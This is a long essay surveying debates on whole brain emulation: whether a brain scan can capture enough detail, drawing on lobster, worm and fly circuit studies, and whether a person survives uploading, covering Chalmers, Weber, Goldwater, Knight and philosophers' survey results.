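Even if a digital computer can perform the computations that make up a mind, uploading a person requires a scan that recovers the computations in their own brain (premise D). The computational theories don't specify what the scan has to record, which is the problem of grain. They imply that some level of the brain's organisation matters, but it might be the pattern of connections between neurons, the strength of each connection, or the behaviour of molecules inside each cell.

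If scale separation holds, modellers can ignore detail below some level, but they still have to work out which level that is. Linssen and Koene note that Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels, from representing a whole population of neurons with a single equation to tracking individual molecules. Even at the right level, engineers would have to infer how each part behaves from its structure.

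### Is there a level where the detail stops mattering?

Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the brain probably has no clean division between software and hardware. McLean's target is the claim that a conventional computer, small enough to fit on Earth and running at normal speed, could have a particular brain's conscious experience by simulating it. This would require a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

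- It is simple enough for such a computer to run.
- It is "causally closed", so the description at one moment is enough to predict the description at the next, without any lower-level details.
- It includes everything that determines the person's experience.

These conditions are about what a computer could run, but they also affect premise D, because a scan would have to supply whatever details the description includes.

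The simplest candidate is a description of which neurons are firing. McLean thinks it fails the second condition because many other things affect firing. Cao's example is ATP, a molecule that supplies energy and breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing. Adding ATP to the description helps only if the description can also predict where the ATP will go, which depends on temperature, electric fields and ion channels. Each addition complicates the description and may require others.

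McLean also argues that there was no selective pressure to keep the levels apart. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind. McLean compares natural selection to a hurried programmer who adds each new feature wherever it will fit, until nobody can change one part of the code without affecting the rest.

In the discussion of McLean's post, Charlie Steiner replied that no interesting system is causally closed. Steiner's laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, but nobody would include the fault in a description of its software. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and said the brain has less of it than people might expect. This is a significant concession, because McLean must then show that ATP affects neurons enough to matter.

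Rafael Harth suggested that ATP might only introduce errors that would be better left out of a simulation. McLean answered that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one probably matters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that the ones that matter would also have to take a lot of computation to simulate, or modellers could just add them.

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, still largely believes that the mind depends on signals between neurons. Herd thinks those signals carry enough information and change quickly enough to account for conscious experience, and that other mechanisms mostly help or regulate them. Herd argues that if consciousness depended on all the interactions McLean lists, a magnetic field or an electrolyte imbalance would knock people out. This is good evidence that consciousness in general is robust, but weaker evidence that someone's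 personality and memories would survive a crude simulation. Herd expects a rough simulation to produce something like an average human's experience.

Steven Byrnes questioned whether an emulation has to match the brain so exactly. If a building manager sets the basement thermostat to 20.1°C instead of 20°C, the difference will eventually change the course of a tenant's thoughts, but the tenant is still the same person. Byrnes made a similar point about the video game *Super Mario 64*. Versions built for different processors may round numbers differently, so the same long series of button presses eventually gives different results, but players would still recognise them as the same game.

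Byrnes's examples show that an emulation need only reproduce what a brain does reliably. This is a good reply to McLean's strict version of the claim, and it fits Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for noise. But the examples don't show which details the reliable behaviour depends on. Adenosine, for instance, makes people sleepy every day, so its effect isn't noise. Only experiments can settle how much of such detail an emulation needs.

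### Different circuits, same rhythm

Some of the best evidence comes from a small circuit that controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit on a computer as three cells joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, including zero, and made five or six versions of each cell with different mixtures of ion channels. They then simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

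About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. To find the most realistic ones, the researchers compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the normal range on every feature. Yet these circuits differed greatly from one another. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers tested, including zero.

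This is encouraging for uploading because it suggests that a circuit can work without exact values. But the values still have to fit together, since almost 98% of the combinations failed to produce a realistic rhythm. A scan that got every synapse slightly wrong, independently of the others, might produce a combination that doesn't work.

The study also shows that synapses alone don't determine the rhythm. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells had different ion channels. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used a modified version of the same model and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own electrical properties. This is a problem for uploading because electron microscopes show synapses well but reveal little about ion channels.

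Recording the circuit's activity wouldn't fully solve the problem. Engineers could adjust a model until its rhythm matched the recording, but hundreds of very different circuits might match equally well and could behave differently in conditions that nobody had recorded.

These results come from models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich question in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. The pattern does appear in more than one model, though. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a different set of simulated circuits that all fired in the same order, even though seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

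### Chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out

A circuit's behaviour can also change while its wiring stays the same. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that alter how neurons respond to their inputs. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who explain that a neuromodulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch a whole circuit on or off.

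Researchers have observed such changes in crabs, which have a stomach circuit much like the lobster's. One neuron in the crab's circuit normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, researchers silenced another neuron and bathed the circuit in a neuromodulator, and the first neuron then took part in the pyloric rhythm and a slower one at once. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, researchers cut off the neuromodulators that the circuit receives from the rest of the nervous system, which slowed the pyloric rhythm and changed the relative timing of its bursts.

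An emulation therefore probably needs to include neuromodulators, but a scan may not have to record their levels at the time, since these change constantly in a living person. If engineers started with typical levels, the upload might wake in an odd mood and then recover. It would be more serious to miss the receptors that determine how each neuron responds to these chemicals, or the processes that regulate them, because those errors would persist.

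### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have come closest to emulating animals with very small brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes progress on mapping how neurons connect (the connectome) and on recording the activity of individual neurons.

| Animal | Connections mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
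| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with only 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients |

The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated it, partly because signals don't always follow the wiring. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and others activated individual neurons with light and measured how the rest responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often spread differently from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

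BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons along with its body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of a living worm. The lobster study suggests that other settings might have matched just as well. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Like every other worm simulation in the survey, it also leaves out neuropeptides, a large family of neuromodulators.

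Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results imply that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from a fly's connectome. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* had earlier modelled 20,089. In the newer model, every neuron follows the same simple rule. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage drifts back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections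 and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The researchers left only the strength per synapse free to adjust and took every other quantity from earlier work.

To test the model, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also extended the proboscis. The model was correct for 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no effect for every type would have been correct for 92.

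Other results are harder to dismiss. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this, although earlier work had linked those neurons to attraction. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated a neuron that moves the proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the experiment on 106 neuron types.

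The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it can't show what happens when one neuron stops another's normal firing. This is probably why its predictions for some inhibitory neurons were wrong. Its prediction was also wrong for a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, differences in the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger.

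These results show that a wiring diagram can capture much of what a brain does, even with a crude model of each neuron. But the researchers tested predictions from one fly's connectome on other flies, so the results reflect what flies have in common. Uploading a person also requires capturing what makes that person's brain different from others. The experiments don't show whether the model would remember anything the original fly had learned. Individual wiring varies even in worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

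Supercomputers can now run simplified models the size of a mammal's brain, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but researchers don't have the data to make these models copies of particular brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. It projects that the cost of mapping will fall from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 to about $1 by 2030. A human connectome would still cost around $100 billion, and it would show only the wiring.

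Recording activity is likely to remain harder than mapping structure. Researchers can spend years imaging preserved tissue, but they have to record a brain's activity while the person or animal is alive and, ideally, moving around. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, then applying the method to larger brains. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) makes a similar proposal, starting with a map of the worm's molecules as well as its wiring.

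Premise D depends heavily on this plan. If it works for human neurons, a scan of preserved tissue might be enough. Otherwise, engineers would have to guess many of the properties that determine how a person's neurons behave.

### Testing for fidelity

Linssen and Koene suggest deciding how much detail is enough by testing the result. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. More detail should improve fidelity, but it takes more resources to collect and simulate. For example, halving the time between steps of a simulation roughly doubles the computing required. But steps that are too long can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and missing synapses might erase memories.

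Some of their tests compare brain activity, such as the intervals between spikes and the correlations between neurons' firing. Others compare abilities and memories. For example, the emulation might solve mazes, name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or answer questions about private events. The aim is to match the original person rather than get the highest score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

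This makes the problem of grain easier to study, because engineers can add a mechanism and see whether the match improves. It doesn't remove the problem. Linssen and Koene say that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Two emulations might pass every test and still differ in situations that the tests didn't cover, as two lobster circuits with the same rhythm might. Many errors, each too small to detect, could also add up to a large one. Linssen and Koene mention that hundreds of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, are associated with intelligence test scores.

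The tests also require a baseline, so someone planning a destructive scan would have to take the behavioural tests first. Researchers could record only a small part of the person's brain activity for comparison. Linssen and Koene expect uploading to change people's desires and personalities, so they suggest testing an upload immediately. They assume that emulation will work, so their proposal is a way to choose between emulations but doesn't show that a scan could produce a good one.

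### Mandelbaum and Hanson

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that computational theories of mind don't justify optimism about whole brain emulation. He accepts that emulation looks feasible at first if the mind is a kind of computer. He finds it reasonable to define beliefs by their functional roles, but is more doubtful about defining experiences and motivations that way. He doesn't think embodiment is a serious obstacle, since engineers who could copy a brain could probably supply a body and some surroundings.

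His main argument concerns grain. Emulation appeals to people because it seems to let engineers copy a mind without understanding it. They would only have to copy the parts and their connections, and Mandelbaum takes the connectome to be the level most theorists have in mind. But drugs can calm or excite someone within minutes, probably without changing the connectome, and hormones such as testosterone affect behaviour too. He concludes that we must choose between two views:

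- The biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology.
- "Subneural functionalism", on which the mind is still a matter of functional roles, but things smaller than neurons fill them.

The first view rejects computational functionalism, at least for consciousness. The second is compatible with it but makes emulation much harder, because engineers would need to understand and record far more. He thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term if they had to copy every molecule.

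The drug example shows that the connectome doesn't determine someone's mood, but a scan might not need to record individual molecules. A model could represent the amount of serotonin around a neuron with one number. Mandelbaum's second option therefore ranges from adding a few chemical variables to copying everything, and his evidence doesn't show how much detail is needed.

Mandelbaum adds that an upload without consciousness might be useless, because it could amount to a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control. Desire seems to involve feeling, so an unconscious upload might have no motivation. It might also have no beliefs, if having beliefs requires having desires.

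The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He accepts that we couldn't be sure an upload was conscious, and that emulation gets harder as the necessary detail increases, but says that people in the field have known both for decades and that most of them never expected the connections alone to be enough. He rejects the claim that uploads would be useless, because an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain and so would do the same work. He adds that employers don't need to know whether their workers' motivations are real.

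A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson had misread the paper. According to the student, Mandelbaum never says that an upload made only from a connectome would behave like the original. Mandelbaum asks whether your connectome would duplicate you if you were full of energy and the copy were "a sickly sloth", which is a difference in behaviour. The student still thought Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

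Each side is right about part of the paper. When Mandelbaum discusses energy and mood, he means a copy that leaves out chemistry and therefore behaves differently. Hanson can say that such a copy isn't an emulation, but then he needs a reason to think that anyone could make a real one. Elsewhere, Mandelbaum supposes that the biological theory is true only of consciousness and asks whether the connectome could capture the rest of the mind. If it did, the upload would behave normally whether or not it felt anything, and Hanson's reply would succeed.

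The dispute matters more to an employer than to someone hoping to survive. Hanson's definition covers only behaviour, while Sandberg and Bostrom's also requires an emulation to work the same way inside. An upload that did your job perfectly could meet Hanson's definition even if the scan had missed the computation that made up your mind.

### Difficult or impossible?

In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, McLean distinguishes a practical version of computational functionalism from a theoretical one. The practical version is about simulations that people could realistically run, while the theoretical version allows a simulation with any amount of detail. McLean's argument about software and hardware targets only the practical version. Mandelbaum also says he hasn't shown uploading to be impossible.

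Evidence that more detail matters can't by itself show that premise D is false in principle, because a better scanner might record that detail. But the need for more detail could make uploading to a digital computer so demanding that nobody ever does it. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta considers the related possibility that engineers who want artificial intelligence to match the brain's abilities may have to build with biological materials, if those abilities depend heavily on the properties of living cells. Mandelbaum similarly says that putting someone's wiring diagram into hardware just like ours would amount to cloning a brain, not emulating one.

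For a particular person, though, premise D could be permanently false. If preserving a brain destroys something that the person's memories depend on, and engineers can't work out what it was from what remains, no later scanner can recover it. People who have their brains frozen today are betting that this won't happen, and nobody can yet check by testing an emulation.

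## Could an upload have my kind of mind without being me?

Suppose a scan of a frozen brain recovers the computations that made up someone's mind, a digital computer performs them, and a conscious being wakes up with that person's memories, habits and sense of humor. Premises A to D would then all be true, but premise E, that the person survives as whatever performs the computations, could still be false.

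To show that two people can have the same kind of mind without being the same person, Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him down to the last molecule. The twin has the same organisation, and so presumably the same conscious states. The two are qualitatively identical, meaning they have exactly the same qualities, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

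Sameness of organisation therefore can't settle who survives. It is the reason for expecting an upload to be conscious, by way of the argument about replacing neurons with chips, but the twin has it too and is somebody else. This doesn't show that an upload is also somebody else. Nobody made the twin by copying a brain, whereas an upload remembers a childhood because the original person had one. Whether that causal link is enough depends on what it takes for a person to go on existing. There are several theories:

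- Biological theories: a person lasts as long as their brain or their living body does.
- Psychological theories: a person lasts as long as their memories, character and other mental states continue in the right way, with earlier states causing later ones. A narrow version requires this to happen in one continuing piece of mental hardware, normally a brain. A wide version allows any causal route, including a scan and a data file.
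- Closest-continuer theories: a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits.
- Further-fact theories: whether someone survives is a fact over and above the physical and psychological ones. People who believe in souls often think this.

Biological theorists are likely to regard destructive uploading as death, while people who accept the wide psychological theory are likely to regard it as survival. Chalmers leans towards a psychological theory but is not sure of it, and he gives an argument for each side.

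### Two Daves

Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday and left his brain and body unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave still owns Dave's possessions and DigiDave doesn't, because BioDave *is* Dave. Chalmers builds an argument against destructive uploading on this:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
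3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the computer may run exactly the same program in both cases. The only difference is what happens to a brain somewhere else.

Closest-continuer theorists reject that premise. They can say that Dave's closest continuer is BioDave if BioDave exists, and DigiDave otherwise. But then a technician could prevent Dave from surviving as the program by forgetting to destroy his brain, without touching the computer. Some people find it unacceptable that their survival could depend on something so remote from them.

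Another response is to reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave. If both are Dave, they are the same person, even though one might have a headache while the other doesn't.

The philosopher Derek Parfit offers a third option. He considers a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into separate bodies, where each works well on its own. Parfit thinks the original person is identical to neither resulting person but has a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters, not identity. If uploading is branching of this kind, Dave can accept the whole argument and still look forward to life as DigiDave. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, though it raises awkward questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave while both are alive. The reply also changes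 what people can expect if premise E is true. Someone who wants to be there in person, not just have the right sort of successor, may not be satisfied.

### One per cent a month

The opposing argument begins with gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, so after 100 months none of his biological brain is left. Dave*ₙ* is the person after *n* months, and Dave₀ is Dave himself.

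1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first must think that replacing 1% of a brain can turn one person into another. If the surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, the critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron could kill someone. In that case, the ordinary death of a neuron might also kill people without their noticing.

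A critic might do better to say that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies gradually. Chalmers finds no reason to describe the process that way. The matter in an ordinary brain also changes over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

Chalmers then strengthens the case by supposing that Dave is awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next. If nothing interrupts it at any moment, it continues through the whole process as a single stream. If there is a single stream, Dave survives. He regards such continuity as an extremely strong basis for saying that a person has survived.

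Now the surgeons take hours instead of months, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit they replace everything at once, which is instant destructive uploading. It is hard to see why a few seconds should determine whether Dave lives or dies, so if he survives the slow procedure, he seems to survive the instant one too.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one must be wrong. According to Chalmers, the best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. Replacing a ship's planks one by one leaves the same ship, but building a duplicate from scratch arguably produces a new one. He is inclined to be optimistic about both procedures, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and would be happy to undergo gradual uploading.

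### Does speed matter?

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently make that distinction. They suppose that both procedures produce identical artificial brains made of billions of artificial neurons. They then introduce an intermediate procedure, in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones at the same instant.

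Scan-and-copy seems to differ from instant replacement mainly in distance, because the new brain might be across the room. But Wiley and Koene point out that even an artificial neuron right beside the original is 10 to 100 microns away, centre to centre. They ask how survival could depend on whether the distance is microns or metres, and where the limit would be. They also calculate that ten microns for each of 100 billion neurons adds up to 1,000 kilometres. This sum proves little, because each neuron's replacement is still only microns away, but the question about the limit is fair.

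Instant and gradual replacement differ in speed. Engineers would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, and about a million every second to finish in one day. Wiley and Koene see no principled way to set a speed limit either, and they think it makes no sense to say that a faster procedure yields someone who is 30% the original person and 70% somebody new. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve the person or both fail to. They favour the view that both do, and they treat nondestructive uploading as branching.

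Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement does affect whether an ordinary object remains the same object. A car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but not if they scrap all the parts in one afternoon and assemble the same model from new ones.

Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. Suppose an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an established part of the whole. Replacing one part per unit of time leaves 97 established parts and three new ones after ten units. Replacing five per unit leaves 85 established parts, and replacing ten per unit leaves 70. Replacing all 100 at once leaves no established parts, and nothing in the old object directly produces the next state of the new one.

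According to Weber, gradual uploading involves one piece of mental hardware that slowly changes from tissue to silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy involve two pieces. On the narrow psychological theory, the person survives only the gradual procedure. A biological theorist could reach the same verdict because gradual replacement can leave the rest of the living body intact.

This is a good answer to the argument from identical products. As Weber notes, a perfect duplicate of someone's future self would not be that person if it had no causal connection to them, so two identical brains can belong to different people. The answer is less helpful to someone choosing a procedure, because the model assumes that new parts take three units of time to become established, and nobody knows how long a chip in a brain would take. If the chip only had to exchange a few signals with its neighbours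 to become established, a fast replacement might be as safe as a slow one.

The problem of the limit also remains. Weber accepts that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a person has survived, as it already is for some ships. People find this hard to believe about themselves, and Weber suggests that this is because they imagine the case from the inside, where they can't conceive of a borderline experience. That may be right. But the argument also depends on the narrow theory, and supporters of the wide one will deny that survival requires the same hardware. Weber therefore shows that someone can reasonably accept gradual uploading and refuse scan-and-copy, but does not show that scan-and-copy is fatal.

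### A person as something like a book

Wiley and Koene support their optimism by comparing a person to a book or a song, which is one work however many copies there are. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading can't preserve anyone unless this comparison is literally true.

As a child, Goldwater couldn't understand how a fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine scans the page and sends instructions for printing the same marks on another sheet, so the original stays where it is. Uploading a file works the same way, since the receiving computer makes a copy. The machines transmit information, which is abstract and can have many instances.

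A novel still exists if every paper copy burns after it has been scanned, but if a painting is photographed and the canvas then burns, only a picture of it is left. So uploading preserves a person only if people are like novels in this respect. One person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies, and all of them would be equally genuine.

Goldwater adds that the leading theories of identity treat people as particular things, like paintings. These include many psychological theories, even though they may seem to support uploading. Their supporters often imagine moving a person's memories by transplanting the brain, which moves the original object instead of copying the information in it.

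Gradual uploading looks like a counterexample, since Dave seems to survive it without being abstract. Goldwater answers that it isn't uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit isn't faxing it, and that Dave ends up as a cyborg who hasn't escaped the death of his body. Weber considers the point about the word "uploading" merely verbal. The point about death is more serious, but it doesn't apply to every version of the procedure. If nanotransfer devices moved the processing out of the skull, all of Dave's thinking would end up in a machine that could outlast his body, though nobody had transmitted a copy of him as a whole.

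Goldwater's argument is also compatible with Parfit's view, which Goldwater sets aside because it denies that identity is what matters. The argument counts most against people who want uploading by scan to preserve a unique individual.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, had already embraced the idea that one person could have many instances, using the distinction between types and tokens. A page of English might contain twenty tokens of the word "the", all instances of one type. People who think a person can't branch argue that replicas are numerically different from one another, and that preserving a person means preserving numerical identity. Walker applies the same reasoning to *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's manuscript is lost, and no two printed copies are the same object, but anyone can still read the play he wrote.

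Walker holds that theories requiring the same body are correct about tokens, and psychological theories are correct about types. Destructive uploading therefore destroys the token person but saves the type. He thinks this can be worthwhile. In his example, you are about to have a stroke that will ruin your memory and intelligence, and aliens offer to make a healthy replica, but only one of the two bodies can live. Most people he asked preferred the replica. He compares this with preferring a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play to Shakespeare's own manuscript with the last two pages missing.

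That poll was informal, and the preference may not be a belief about survival, though Walker tries to exclude other motives by stipulating that the choice is selfish. A more basic worry is that a type survives too easily. A play still exists when nobody is performing it. If a person's type is like that, it could survive in a scan that nobody ever ran. But only tokens have experiences, so this would be no comfort to anyone who wanted to see their grandchildren grow up. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* also treats personal identity as more like a type than a token, so the same worry applies to it.

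Goldwater discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Eric Olson, that abstract objects don't do anything. The suggested answer is that a person's bodies do things on the person's behalf, much as someone who believes in souls can still say "I run fast" when their body does the running. But if each body does its own thinking and feeling, a person facing destructive uploading may care more about the body that is about to stop.

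Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, objects to uploading mainly because instances of a mind would be hard to tell apart. Uploading assumes that a mind can move from one material vessel to another, but on the embodied view, a mind's identity depends on the details of its physical constituents. According to Cappuccio, if a mind is only a formal pattern, nobody can pick it out as one individual. Cappuccio argues that this problem has "nothing to do with" uploading's functionalist or computationalist assumptions, and has only a secondary connection with artificial consciousness.

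A detailed enough pattern might distinguish Dave from everyone else alive today, just as the text of *Hamlet* distinguishes it from *Macbeth*, but it can't distinguish BioDave from DigiDave at the moment of copying. To tell them apart, we need to know which physical system each one is, and then we are no longer treating either as only a pattern. Cappuccio is therefore right that someone could accept computational functionalism and still object to uploading for this reason. But the objection applies only to people who think that a person is a pattern. A supporter of uploading could say instead that a person is a physical system that runs a pattern, and that this system can change its parts.

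### Knight's argument from relativity

Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, tries to show that copying a conscious person leads to a contradiction. The argument has three assumptions:

- Supervenience: some physical state is enough by itself to produce a given conscious state of a person.
- Identity: that conscious state belongs to a particular person, and if the physical state develops into another that produces consciousness, the same person has the new experience.
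- Copiability: the same physical state can occur elsewhere without preventing other instances of it from developing.

Suppose scientists record the physical state that produces Alice's consciousness and recreate it in two places, so far apart that no signal can pass between them during the experiment. According to Knight, the first two assumptions imply that each copy is Alice. The copies open their eyes and see different things. Does Alice see neither view, only one, or both?

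She must see at least one, because each copy would produce her experience if it were alone, and the distant one can't interfere. Nothing could select just one. The earlier copy can't take priority, for example, because in special relativity observers who move differently can disagree about which of two such distant events came first. And she can't see both, because what happens in each place depends only on what is there. Knight concludes that the assumptions can't all be true, and either conscious states can't be copied or they don't belong to people who last through time. Since anyone can copy software, no program could produce the conscious states of a lasting person.

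The weak step in Knight's argument is the claim that each copy is Alice. Computational functionalists believe that the right physical organisation is enough for a certain *kind* of conscious state. Knight needs it to be enough for a particular person's conscious state, and the twin example shows that these are different. If the copies are two people who both remember Alice's life, they can see different views without contradiction, and each can remain the same person from then on.

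Knight replies that in this case the scientists have failed to copy *Alice*. That may be true, but it is an objection to premise E and gives no reason to doubt that the copies are conscious or that computation made them so.

Someone who accepts branching can also say that Alice survives as both, even though no single experience includes both views. Knight dismisses arguments about branching as circular because they assume that copying is possible. But he assumes this himself to derive a contradiction, so his opponents can also describe what would happen if copying were possible.

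Knight defends the Identity assumption partly by arguing that science depends on it, because the scientist who plans an experiment must be the same person who reads the result. But science doesn't seem to require this, since a scientist who branched overnight would still have reliable memories and notes, and colleagues routinely finish one another's experiments.

Knight also considers copies made at different times. Both begin in the same conscious state, so he argues that Alice must experience them as simultaneous, which would require the later copy to affect the earlier one. But two experiences can both feel like "now" even if they happen a year apart.

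Relativity causes trouble for a closest-continuer theorist who breaks ties between equally good copies by choosing the earlier one, because there may be no fact about which copy is earlier. Otherwise relativity adds little to Knight's argument, and he acknowledges that the argument doesn't strictly need it. Although the paper's subtitle is "A Logical Argument Against Computational Theories of Mind", he concedes that the result doesn't rule out conscious programs that lack a lasting identity. The argument comes closest to refuting the claim that a person could survive uploading.

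### Does a computational theory include a theory of identity?

A computational theory of what it takes to have a mind does not settle which later being, if any, is the same person as an earlier one. Someone could consistently believe that people are living organisms, that these organisms think because their brains compute, and that a person stops existing when the organism dies, even if a computer then carries on thinking just as before. Someone else could combine the same theory of mind with a wide psychological theory of identity and expect to wake up in the computer.

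There is some reason to favour the second combination. If having a mind doesn't depend on whether the hardware is tissue or silicon, it can seem odd that changing the hardware should change whose mind it is. But for other things, what kind of thing something is and which particular thing it is are separate questions. A chess set can be made of wood or plastic, yet a plastic copy of your grandfather's chess set is not the set he owned.

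Computational functionalism rules out one reason for thinking that uploading is death, namely that nobody would be there afterwards. It doesn't require the further view that a person literally is a piece of software, which would supply a theory of identity because software can have many instances. Chalmers, for instance, can say that computation gives a system its mind while remaining unsure whether he would survive as that system.

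### Opinions about survival

Philosophers' answers seem to follow their theories of identity. Chalmers reports figures from a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those who held a psychological theory, 67% said the person would survive and 22% said the person would die. Among those who held a biological theory, the figures were 12% and 70%.

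The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, would be survival or death. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and about 18% gave other answers. The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. They put this question to a random sixth of the participants and let the others choose whether to answer it, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

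That result may not reflect views on premise E alone, since some philosophers may have answered "death" because they doubt that an emulation would be conscious. In the same survey, opinion was much closer on teletransportation, where the copy is made of flesh, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. The short description of the question also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or sudden, and many people's answers would depend on that.

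People who work on preserving brains are more optimistic. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. The researchers asked them what they thought of whole brain emulation as a way of being revived themselves, assuming it was done as well as possible.

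| Would it be genuine revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 |

Of the respondents, 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% at least leaned towards no. The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues recruited it from conference speakers and their own contacts. They warn that people in the field are likely to be unusually hopeful about it. They also cite an earlier survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter.

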